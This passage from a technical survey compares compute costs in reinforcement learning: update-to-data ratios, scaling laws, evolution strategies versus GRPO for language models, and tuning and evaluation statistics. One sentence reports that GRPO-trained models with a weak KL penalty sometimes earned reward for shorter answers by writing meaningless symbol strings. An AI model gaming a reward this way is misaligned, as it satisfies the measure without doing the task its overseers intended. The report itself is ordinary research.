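| 4 | 40 | 47 | 110 | 739 |
| 8 | 54 | 60 | 119 | 706 |

The best of these ratios is 0.25 with the fastest simulator, and it rises to 0.5, 2 and finally 8 as the speed falls to ten steps a second, roughly the pace of a physical robot. At that pace, a ratio of 0.25 would take 25 hours instead of 12. Times hardly differ near the best ratio, so a rough estimate of the time per step is enough to choose one.

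The best ratio also depends on the target return, because a higher target needs a larger budget. For DeepMind Control, Rybkin and colleagues found that the best ratio falls as F^−0.53, where F is the budget, so doubling the budget lowers the best ratio by about 31%. They print the same formula, including the constant, for OpenAI Gym, where the network and the relative weight of data and computation are different, so one of the two may be a copying error.

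They tested their predictions by fitting the laws to only some of the results and comparing the curves with the rest. In one test they left out the two largest budgets, and in others the two ratios that needed the most data or the most computation. In the plots, the omitted points are close to the curves, but the paper gives no error percentages.

Two choices by Rybkin and colleagues make their data look cleaner than the runs were. They smoothed each learning curve into one that never falls before measuring the steps to the target, so an agent that reaches the target and then collapses still counts as a success. They also left BRO's runs at a ratio of 8 out of the budget fits for DeepMind Control, because BRO periodically resets its network and the return falls after each reset.

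### Network size and minibatch size

Computation can also go into a larger network. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied the width of the value network from 256 to 4,096 units per layer and the ratio from 1 to 8, with some tests at 16. They ran a full search over width, ratio and minibatch size on only four of their 17 simulated tasks. Data for the other 13 came from earlier BRO runs with a constant minibatch of 128.

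Small networks did worse with large minibatches, while large networks benefited from them. To find out why, Fu and colleagues also had the agent play in a second copy of the environment and kept the records of that play out of training. Larger minibatches reduced the error on the training records at every network size. On the unseen records, the error of networks 256 or 512 units wide stayed level or rose as minibatches grew.

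They trace this to the targets the network learns to match, which, as in DQN, an older copy of the network helps to produce. A small network cannot keep its estimates for different situations separate, so correcting one disturbs others, including those used for the next targets. A large minibatch averages out the noise in the gradient, so the network moves more directly towards these poor targets. The noisier gradient from a small minibatch limits the damage.

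They tested the explanation by training a second value network to match the first one's targets without influencing them. When the first network was small, the second had a high error on unseen records, whatever its size. When the first was 2,048 units wide, a second network of 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets quite well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the ability to fit them.

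At a ratio of 8, the best minibatch size varied about 40-fold between network sizes, but the size chosen only has to be roughly right. Minibatches two to eight times too large raised the data needed by 18–19%, and those eight to sixteen times too small raised it by 52%.

To predict the data requirement, Fu and colleagues added a term for network size:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

The fitted model's average error over four tasks was 10.0% on the combinations used for fitting, 14.9% on combinations between them, and 18.0% on larger ratios and networks. Under the formula for computation per step, a 1% increase in either the ratio or network size adds the same amount of computation, so the best split is where either increase would save the same amount of data.

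Using extra computation only to raise the ratio took 26% more data on average than the best split, and using it only to enlarge the network took 11% more. Fu and colleagues recommend starting with a larger network and a mild increase in the ratio.

### Two meanings of "compute"

Fu and colleagues leave minibatch size out of their measure of compute, which is proportional to σ × N × D. They reason that a GPU processes a minibatch's examples in parallel, so a larger minibatch hardly lengthens training. They also train the policy at every update, whereas Rybkin and colleagues assume one policy update per step.

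The two definitions give very different compute figures for the same runs. In Cheetah Run, raising the ratio from 1 to 8 multiplies compute by 2.1 under the 2025 law of Rybkin and colleagues and by 5.8 under the later definition. The figures differ because the number of updates rises 5.8-fold while the minibatch shrinks, and only the first definition includes the minibatch size.

The first definition counts operations, which matter for energy use and on a fully loaded GPU. The second is closer to the waiting time when the GPU has spare capacity, because updates must run one after another. Kim and colleagues report that FlashSAC's minibatch of 2,048 nearly saturates their GPU, so a larger one would probably take longer. With BRO's minibatches of a few hundred, the second definition may predict the time better, and the training times above would then favour somewhat lower ratios.

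### Why high ratios used to fail

Real agents eventually get worse as the ratio rises, although the data law implies that their data requirement should keep falling. In the tests of *AltNet*, SAC improved when the ratio went from 1 to 8, but did much worse at 32. *R2R2* (2026) reports that standard off-policy algorithms long kept the ratio at 1 or below to avoid overfitting, and that the recent trend is towards about 20.

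One cause arises early in training, when the memory holds few records and a high ratio makes the algorithm train on them repeatedly. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes the resulting *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early experience. This risk decreases as the memory fills.

Another cause is runaway value estimates. A value network learns from targets based on its own estimates, so an error can make later errors larger. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, using 612 runs with deliberately fragile networks, 2,048 units wide and without normalisation. They ran one setup, Walker2d at a ratio of 4, with 64 random seeds. Within 80,000 steps, 31 runs diverged so badly that an automatic guard stopped them.

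Inactive units, which researchers often treat as a sign of trouble, did not predict divergence. On HalfCheetah at a ratio of 16, more than three quarters of the value network's units were inactive, yet the agent kept learning. The growth of the value estimates by step 15,000 was a much better predictor. Network size also mattered, since standard networks with 256 units per layer showed no runaway growth on Walker2d in 40,000 steps at a ratio of 16.

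Several remedies have made high ratios usable:

- REDQ trains an ensemble of value networks, and DroQ gets similar benefits at lower cost with *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training (Bista recommends both when experience is expensive and gradients are cheap).
- Periodic resets restart the network while keeping its memory of past experience.
- Normalisation layers keep the signals inside the network at a steady scale.
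- Some methods add records generated by a learned model of the environment.

The remedies have drawbacks. An ensemble multiplies the computation per update. When Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation to the value network on Walker2d, none of 32 runs diverged, compared with 17 of 32 without it, but the median return was lower. A remedy also changes the trade-off between data and computation, so the constants fitted for BRO, which uses normalisation and resets, don't describe plain SAC.

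### Work of 2026

FlashSAC makes far fewer updates per new environment step with fast GPU simulators than with a single CPU simulator, as expected when new data is quicker to generate. The GPU setting is less extreme than it looks because its minibatches are large. DQN makes 128 times as many updates per new step but trains on only twice as many examples.

*MATCHA* (2026), which trains several agents together with a learned model of their environment, found that higher ratios of updates to data saved data but lengthened training almost in proportion to the ratio. In wall-clock time, the agents learned about equally fast at all the ratios tested, and slightly faster at the lower ones. A lower ratio brings in more fresh data for the same number of updates.

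Although data is hard to collect on real robots, *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) uses modest update-to-data ratios of 5 for a robot arm and a race car and about 1 for a four-legged robot. The researchers expected higher ratios to save data, but chose conservative values to keep learning stable. Because a gradient update usually takes longer than the robot's control cycle, they ran the updates separately from the control loop, with 1,250 per episode.

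*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) examines the on-policy method A2C, where the main trade is between network size and frames. Compute is the number of operations per frame times the number of frames. In the game Craftax, ten times the compute called for a network that used about 2.7 times as many operations per frame, leaving room for 3.7 times as many frames. At ten times the largest amount of compute used to fit the scaling law, the network size it predicted was 3% above the best size in Craftax and 31% above the best size in another game, Starpilot.

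With another tenfold increase in compute, Zheng and colleagues' agent scored 54.0% in Craftax, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier result. It trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier agent on 4 billion, because they aimed to use compute efficiently rather than save data.

### How far the laws reach

The constants are specific to each task. In the DeepMind Control fits, D_min ranges from 24,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart to 380,000 for getting a humanoid to stand, and estimating it for a new task requires trial runs. All the value-based tasks involve simulated robots. Fu and colleagues leave larger networks and tasks with camera images or language to future work.

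Some environments may have no simple law for this trade-off. In Craftax, a larger network was ahead at a small budget, behind at three times that budget, and ahead again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues suspect that at the middle budget the agent swapped one skill for another, giving up fights once it learned to enter a dungeon. This swap would need no extra capacity, so the smaller network would gain from seeing more frames for the same compute. They doubt that one law can cover arbitrary environments.

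The laws are also fitted curves without a theory behind them. The data law has three free constants, and Rybkin and colleagues fitted it to five to seven ratios per benchmark. Other formulas could fit so few points equally well and still give different predictions for a ratio of 30.

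## Evolution strategies and policy gradients in training language models

In robot control, a simulator produces the experience and a GPU learns from it, so collecting data and learning from it use separate resources. When the policy is a language model, its own forward passes produce the experience, so both steps largely use the same computing resources.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the text so far is the observation, and an answer is an episode. The reward usually comes once, at the end, when a program checks the answer. In the Countdown task, for example, the model gets a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

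### From frames to answers and tokens

The natural replacement for the frame count is the number of answers scored. This measures experience, but the number of tokens is a better measure of computation, because one answer may have 50 tokens and another 3,000. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, one after another, because the model must choose each token before it can choose the next. The program keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each pass processes only the newest one.

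In this section, U is the computation needed for a forward pass on one token. For a model with 7 billion weights, U is about 7 billion multiply-adds, 750 times as many as for the large DQN network. GPU-hours measure the cost of the run, and memory limits which models fit on a GPU and how many answers it can generate at once.

### GRPO

Researchers usually compare evolution with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method from 2024 that became standard after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. Unlike A3C and PPO, GRPO has no critic. It compares several answers to the same question with one another:

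1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. A backward pass makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. A limit on how much each probability change can count keeps the update small.

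If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Some versions add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's.

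For each token of an answer, GRPO needs one forward pass to generate it, another to train on it, and a backward pass that takes as much computation as two forward passes, for a total of 4 U. Training could in principle reuse the first forward pass, as A3C does, but fast text-generation programs normally discard the intermediate results that training needs. The KL penalty adds a forward pass through the original model. Evolution strategies (ES), which perturb the weights and score whole answers, need only the forward pass that generates the token, or 1 U.

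### Three million answers to Countdown

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to every weight of seven open Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used a population of 30, whereas Salimans and colleagues had tested about 10,000 perturbed networks per update for models thousands of times smaller. The difference in episodes is smaller, because each of the 30 candidates answered all 200 training questions, for a total of 6,000 answers per update.

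They ran 500 updates, which makes 3 million answers, and stopped the reinforcement-learning runs after the same number. They tested PPO and several implementations of GRPO, including Dr.GRPO, a variant that normalises the scores differently. All figures are percentages of 2,000 unseen Countdown problems solved:

| Model | Untrained | First GRPO version, groups of 8 | Best reinforcement-learning result | ES |
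|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 13.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 30.9 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest on every model, by 1 to 17 points, but the choice of GRPO implementation mattered about as much. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a better implementation raised GRPO's score from 13.9% to 27.8%, a larger gain than ES's lead over the next-best method.

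Equal answers do not mean equal computation. Suppose that the answers average 500 tokens, so that each method writes 1.5 billion tokens:

| | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 3 million | 3 million |
| Forward passes to write the answers | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Forward passes to train | 0 | 1.5 billion |
| Backward passes | 0 | 1.5 billion |
| Operations | 1.5 billion U | 6 billion U |

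ES uses a quarter of the computation that the policy-gradient method does. Of the 4.5 billion U it saves, 3 billion come from skipping the backward passes and 1.5 billion from skipping the forward passes that precede them in training. These proportions hold for any answer length, as long as both methods generate answers of the same length.

### Whether the factor of three survives

On Atari, evolution strategies (ES) need a third as many operations as policy gradients. For language models, they need a third as many, or a quarter if the policy-gradient program repeats the forward pass. The reduction in wall-clock time can be much smaller.

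Generation is slow for the number of operations it takes because the GPU has to fetch all the weights from memory for each new token, so each fetch serves only one token per answer. In training, all the tokens of an answer are already known and the GPU processes them in parallel, so one fetch serves hundreds of tokens. Generating many answers at once narrows the difference.

As an illustration, take the model with 7 billion weights and a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ multiply-adds a second in training. The table shows the GPU-hours for the 3 million answers if generation runs at the same speed or more slowly:

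| Speed of generation, per operation | ES | GRPO | GRPO's time / ES's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 29 | 117 | 4.0 |
| 3 times slower | 88 | 175 | 2.0 |
| 10 times slower | 292 | 379 | 1.3 |
| 30 times slower | 875 | 963 | 1.1 |

The old factor of three disappears once generation is more than 1.5 times slower than training. ES may even generate more slowly than GRPO. All of GRPO's answers in an update come from the same weights, so they can share one large batch. In the setup of Qiu and colleagues, only the 200 answers from the same candidate can share a batch. GRPO can also process a question once and reuse the result for every answer in the group.

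Extra GPUs don't restore the advantage. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, 500 updates require up to 512,000 sequential token steps. At 20 milliseconds each, these take up to 2.8 hours with either method, and GRPO's training passes add comparatively little if enough GPUs share them.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports quite different results from a measured comparison of ES and GRPO on the same hardware for the same wall-clock time. The paper's version of ES, EGGROLL, ran on RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models that need little memory per answer.

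| | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion weights, 1 GPU: answers in parallel | 1,024 | 64 |
| Updates | 618 | 915 |
| Answers scored, at one parallel batch per update | 633,000 | 59,000 |
| GSM8K, 7 billion weights, 8 GPUs: answers in parallel | 8,192 | 256 |
| Updates | 260 | 340 |
| Answers scored, at one parallel batch per update | 2.1 million | 87,000 |

On Countdown, ES reached 35% and GRPO 23%. ES also did better on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. If each update used one parallel batch, ES evaluated about 11 times as many answers as GRPO on Countdown and 24 times as many on GSM8K. The ratios are this large because GRPO had to reserve memory for training, so it generated fewer answers at a time. Skipping the backward pass could explain only much smaller ratios.

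The advantage therefore depends partly on this setup. A GRPO program could move its training data off the GPU while it generates answers. Transformers, the usual kind of language model, also need more memory per answer than RWKV. With Qwen transformers, Sarkar and colleagues report performance only similar to GRPO's.

### The replies of 2026

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using Qiu and colleagues' ES code. They used 200 training questions per task, with 30 candidates for ES and groups of 30 for GRPO, so each update again used 6,000 answers with either method. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons across two small models, but its lead was only 3 to 4 points in the four with the Qwen model.

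The two teams share two Countdown experiments:

| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, ES | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, GRPO | 27.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, ES | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, GRPO | 14.9% | 37.6% |

The GRPO figures in the first column come from VERL, the software library that Abdi and colleagues also used. On the Llama model, ES scored nearly the same in both papers, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in Abdi and colleagues' paper. The papers therefore disagree about which method is better on this model because their GRPO results differ. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Abdi and colleagues report peak validation accuracy, which favours whichever method fluctuates more.

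The paper describes the two methods' computation as comparable because, outside Countdown, both peaked after a similar number of updates. But measured in network passes, ES used about a quarter of GRPO's computation, or a fifth when GRPO includes the KL penalty used in the paper. ES scored 3 or 4 points lower with a quarter of the computation, which is a better result than the paper's table suggests.

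Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the opposite ranking with Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights. They trained both methods on 200 questions per task but did not equalize the number of answers or the amount of computation. ES ran for 100 or 300 updates, and in each update 30 candidates answered all 200 questions. GRPO made 20 passes through the questions and generated 8 answers per question in each pass.

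| | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 600,000 | 1.8 million | 32,000 |
| Operations, if answers are equally long (GRPO = 1) | 4.7 | 14 | 1 |
| Countdown | 75.1% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics | 72.4% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| Chemistry | 68.1% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no reading questions | 87.2% | 88.1% | 86.6% |

The longer ES run beat GRPO on all four tasks and the shorter one on three, but the longer run scored 56 times as many answers as GRPO and the shorter one 19 times as many. ES skips three quarters of the work per token, which isn't enough to offset the extra answers. Hoy and colleagues say that both methods had converged, so GRPO might not have gained from more answers, but a reader who wants to use the least computation would choose GRPO here.

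The results don't show which method needs less computation to reach a given score. With the same number of answers, ES scored higher in one study and slightly lower in the other. It also scored higher when both methods had the same number of hours, but on an architecture that suits it.

### Memory, communication and rewards for whole answers

The best-supported advantage of ES is that it needs little memory. GRPO usually trains with the Adam optimiser, which stores two running averages for every weight in addition to the weight and its gradient. At two bytes per number, a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes to run and 56 to train this way, not counting the intermediate results for the backward pass.

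ES would lose this advantage if it held 30 perturbed copies in memory at once, which would take 420 gigabytes. Qiu and colleagues instead store one random seed per candidate, add the noise to the weights one layer at a time, and subtract it after the test. Generating the noise takes very little computation compared with writing the answers. For a model with 4 billion weights, an update needs about 360 billion random numbers, because the program generates each candidate's noise three times. Writing 6,000 answers of 500 tokens each takes about 12 quadrillion multiply-adds, or over 30,000 for each random number.

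This method still tests one candidate at a time on each copy of the model, while EGGROLL can test more than one. It builds each layer's noise by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of random numbers. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a candidate then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All candidates share the large multiplication by the original weights, and each adds its own small correction. Sarkar and colleagues measured EGGROLL running at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary text generation.

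Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate under a simplified model that this restricted noise adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a layer 4,096 units wide, and that this penalty is inversely proportional to width. They also stopped testing each noise vector with both signs, so the same number of tests covers twice as many directions. In 14 comparisons at equal time, on models of up to 14 billion weights, this change improved on EGGROLL 11 times and was never significantly worse. These comparisons are between two versions of ES, so they provide no new evidence about GRPO.

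ES needs less communication than GRPO, as it did on Atari, because the machines exchange only seeds and scores. A GRPO gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which is awkward to move between GPUs at every update. Large laboratories manage it, so the obstacle is cost and engineering effort. Similarly, Sarkar and colleagues call GRPO infeasible for their RWKV model with 14 billion weights because of the memory Adam needs, but DeepSeek used GRPO on a model many times larger by spreading the work over many GPUs.

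Learning from one reward per answer is a less clear advantage for ES, because GRPO also gets only one score per answer. GRPO makes a random choice at every token, so a long answer contains hundreds of choices that could explain its score. ES draws its noise once per candidate and then always takes the most likely token. Qiu and colleagues argue that this makes ES more reliable on long answers, but say they still lack direct evidence for their explanation.

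Whole-model scoring is convenient when the reward depends on several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used ES to train a model so that its answer to a question agrees with its separate statement of whether it knows the answer. A policy-gradient method could also treat the two outputs as one episode and score the pair, so the paper's claim that this is out of reach for standard gradient methods seems too strong.

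ES also seems to keep a wider range of solutions. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found GRPO stronger at *pass@1*, the chance that a single answer is right, while ES gained more at *pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K answers is right. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) uses ES specifically to raise *pass@K*. Which method ranks higher can therefore depend on how many attempts the user allows.

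### The cost in answers and in lost abilities

ES saves computation on each answer but may need many answers. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights to solve small 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. Each of the 2,500 updates tested 32 candidates on 800 puzzles, for a total of 64 million answers, and the trained model solved about two thirds of the test puzzles. They did not run a policy-gradient method on this task, so the experiment shows that ES can learn it but not how ES compares with policy gradients.

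ES needed the most computation when Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a small language model from scratch, a task where ordinary backpropagation works well. With over a million candidates per update, ES reached a lower prediction error than a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per update, 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. That makes sense only for someone with little text and plenty of computation. The two models had different designs, and the transformer used a basic optimiser, so the backpropagation result is probably not the best available.

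Starting from a trained model is much easier for ES. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that larger pretrained models need smaller populations. This is encouraging for ES, but the largest model in the comparisons with GRPO above has 8 billion weights.

The tasks are also small. In an experiment on writing shorter answers, Qiu and colleagues trained on two questions and tested on eight. ES got high rewards without cheating, while GRPO with a weak KL penalty sometimes wrote short strings of meaningless symbols. Two questions are too few to show whether this holds more widely. On harder mathematics, ES was competitive with published GRPO and PPO models, scoring 77–81% on the MATH500 test, compared with 78–81% for the published models. But Qiu and colleagues used those models as released, without matching answers or computation, and chose the ES checkpoints by their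 scores on the test sets.

Accuracy on the trained task also misses what happens to the rest of the model. Most of the noise that ES adds to billions of weights has no effect on the task, so it doesn't cancel out and the weights drift at random. Hoy and colleagues derive the expected distance:

distance² = α² × d × T / N

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of updates and N the population. With their settings (0.00075, 4 billion, 100 and 30), the distance should be about 87. They measured 87.3 after the first task, against 1.0 for GRPO. Nearly all of the movement under ES was therefore noise.

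After training on four tasks in a row, the ES model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. ES did not decline on every test, as it gained 2.2 points on following instructions, where GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues found a clearer decline on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. ES's score kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off and ended about 10% below its peak, while GRPO's stayed stable.

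By the same formula, quadrupling the population halves the distance the weights drift but requires four times as many answers. Hoy and colleagues' shorter run would then need 2.4 million answers per task instead of 600,000, and the weights would still move about 40 times as far as under GRPO.

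## Tuning, repeated runs and other uncounted costs

Most published counts of frames, passes, hours and answers cover one training run with its settings already chosen. Finding those settings takes further runs, and so does checking that a good result wasn't luck. Together, these extra runs can use far more computation than the published one.

### The best five runs out of 50

Mnih and colleagues plotted how fast A3C and three other asynchronous methods learned five Atari games, with DQN for comparison. Each DQN curve averages five runs with the same settings and different random seeds. For the asynchronous methods, they ran 50 experiments per game, each with its own starting network and a learning rate drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.01, and averaged the best five.

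If 50 scores follow a bell curve, the best five average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The five DQN runs were not selected this way, so the plots would probably show A3C ahead even if the two methods were equally good.

Selecting the best runs is unlikely to explain A3C's whole lead, because many of the 50 learning rates were bound to be poor, while DQN's settings were already good. A3C also did well from every starting network over a wide range of learning rates, so the choice of rate probably mattered more than luck. But the time axis shows the hours of a single run, and repeating the experiment would take ten runs for each one included in the results.

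For its comparison on 57 games, "Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning" tuned the learning rate and a limit on gradient size on six games, then kept all settings fixed. This is closer to how it treated DQN, but it doesn't report how many combinations it tried.

Such and colleagues chose the GA's Atari settings from 36 candidates, which they tested on six games. They don't say how long the tests were. If each test was one run of a billion frames, the search took 216 billion frames, compared with 65 billion for the five reported runs on each of 13 games. On 720 cores, the search would take nine days and the reported runs under three. The 13 games include all six used in the search, so the GA's scores on those six may be slightly inflated.

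### Adding the search to the budget

The full budget for a result is roughly

total = settings tried × games × runs per setting × length of a test run + final runs

Suppose someone wants to train one agent on a new game and has one machine for each method. A run takes four days with A3C and eight with DQN, as in the 2016 comparison. The table shows the total time if A3C's learning rate needs tuning but DQN's may not.

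| What the user does | A3C | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Uses known settings for both | 4 days | 8 days |
| Tests five learning rates for A3C, one day each, then trains in full | 9 days | 8 days |
| Tests five learning rates for A3C in full runs and keeps the best | 20 days | 8 days |
| Tests five learning rates for both in full runs | 20 days | 40 days |

A3C keeps its advantage if both methods need tuning but loses it if only A3C does, so comparing them requires knowing how much tuning each one needs on a new problem. The one-day tests take less computation than full runs but are riskier, because the rate that leads after a day may not lead after four.

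Five machines would finish the full-length A3C search in four days, but the core-hours would still rise from 1,536 to 7,680.

### How much a method depends on tuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how much an algorithm's performance depends on tuning its *hyperparameters*, the settings that people choose before training. They rescale the scores on each task so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all results on that task and 1 is the 95th. An algorithm's *sensitivity* is its average rescaled score when tuned separately for each task, minus its average score with the best single set of hyperparameters for all tasks.

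Here is an invented example with two simulated robots:

| Setting | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With separate tuning, the algorithm scores 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.95. The best single setting, C, averages 0.8, so the sensitivity is 0.15. A change that raises the tuned score by 0.05 and the sensitivity by 0.10 would look like progress on a benchmark, but it would lower the score for anyone who can't tune for each task.

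Adkins and colleagues tested several common ways of rescaling PPO's inputs, value targets and advantages, in more than 4.3 million runs. The variants that raised PPO's tuned score also made it more sensitive to its hyperparameters, although many researchers expect such rescaling to make an algorithm easier to tune. The team ran PPO 200 times at each of 625 settings, or 125,000 runs per task. That is feasible with runs of 3 million steps in a fast simulator, but not with runs of 200 million Atari frames.

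By one count, DQN has 16 hyperparameters and Rainbow has 25, excluding the design of the network. Trying three values for each of the nine extra ones would multiply the number of combinations by almost 20,000, so in practice people adjust a few by hand.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gives some support for tuning only a few hyperparameters. Most of the algorithms it covers, which learn from existing datasets, were sensitive to only one to three. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. But in robot control, the most important hyperparameter often changed from one dataset to the next, so tuning only the learning rate could miss most of the variation in performance.

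Some settings that affect results are software defaults that a researcher may never look at. Castro found that DQN's scores changed considerably depending on whether losing a life ends a training episode. The popular libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium leave this option off by default, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 turn it on.

Tuning has also reversed a published ranking. The paper that introduced SimPLe reported that SimPLe beat Rainbow on Atari 100k. Castro points out that a later study found Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), a version of Rainbow tuned for that budget, to be significantly stronger than SimPLe.

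### How many runs a score needs

Early papers on Atari 100k mostly used three or five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five agents (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the benchmark's 26 games. They then drew random sets of 3 to 100 runs and recalculated the median human-normalised score for each set, treating each set as a separate study.

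"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" estimated that the median varied so much that a reliable figure would need 50 to 100 runs per game. In a comparison of SPR with an artificially improved copy of itself, detecting a 25% improvement from medians took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Even with no improvement, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%.

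The median score across games is also biased when it is computed from a few runs, because noise changes which game is in the middle. Suppose an agent always scores 20% in one game, and in two others it scores either 0% or 100% with equal probability. The true averages are 20%, 50% and 50%, so the true median is 50%. But with one run per game, the median is 0% a quarter of the time, 20% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 35%.

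The experiment took 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days, even though Atari 100k is a small benchmark. For the standard 200 million frames, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on 50 or more games take over 1,000 GPU-days. At that rate, 100 runs would take over 20,000 GPU-days, or about 55 years on one GPU. The group therefore looked for ways to learn more from a few runs.

### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

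They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) in place of the median. Suppose an agent has two runs on each of four games, with these human-normalised scores:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| B | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| D | 90% | 900% | 495% |

In order, the eight scores are 0%, 5%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 90% and 900%. The IQM averages the middle four, which gives 37.5%. The mean is 143%, mostly because of one run in game D. If that run had scored 100%, the mean would be 43% and the IQM would still be 37.5%. The median of the four game averages is 31% and depends only on games A and C.

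A *bootstrap interval* shows how much such a figure might change if someone repeated the experiment. The program randomly draws two runs for each game from the two that exist, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the IQM. One draw might take 5 twice in game A, 0 and 30 in B, 60 twice in C, and 90 and 900 in D, for an IQM of 38.75%. There are 256 equally likely draws, and leaving out the lowest and highest 2.5% of their IQMs gives a 95% interval from 18.75% to 50%.

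Drawing separately within each game makes the bootstrap *stratified*, so every game keeps its weight. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 draws. They found these intervals trustworthy with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three, so the interval in this example is too narrow. To compare two algorithms, they recommend an interval for the difference, because the algorithms' separate intervals can overlap even when one algorithm is reliably better.

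Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are more pessimistic. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks to get almost exact answers, then tested how well smaller samples recovered them. Bootstrap intervals became reliable only at about 100 runs per task, and finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more. Their test was harder, though, because they averaged scores instead of using the IQM and required the intervals for all the algorithms to be right at once.

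Far fewer runs are enough when the gap between algorithms is large. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. Averaged over the games, the 5th percentile of Rainbow's runs was 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the 95th percentile of DQN's was 28, so comparing one run of each would almost always rank them correctly.

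### CURL and DER

More runs do not make two papers' scores comparable if the papers measure different things. CURL appeared to improve on DER because its published median was higher, but CURL reported the highest score from ten tests during training, while DER reported the score at the end.

When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, DER's results were far above those published for CURL. DER also did better when they scored both agents at the end of training across 100 runs. The choice of scoring procedure affected the results more than the choice of agent.

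Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem with SUNRISE, another agent built on DER. Its reported scores used the best of eight settings, chosen separately for each game, with three runs per setting. When they applied the same procedure to DER with a dummy setting that changed nothing, they reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent gain. Among eight groups of three runs with identical settings, the best group's average is expected to be about 0.8 single-run standard deviations too high.

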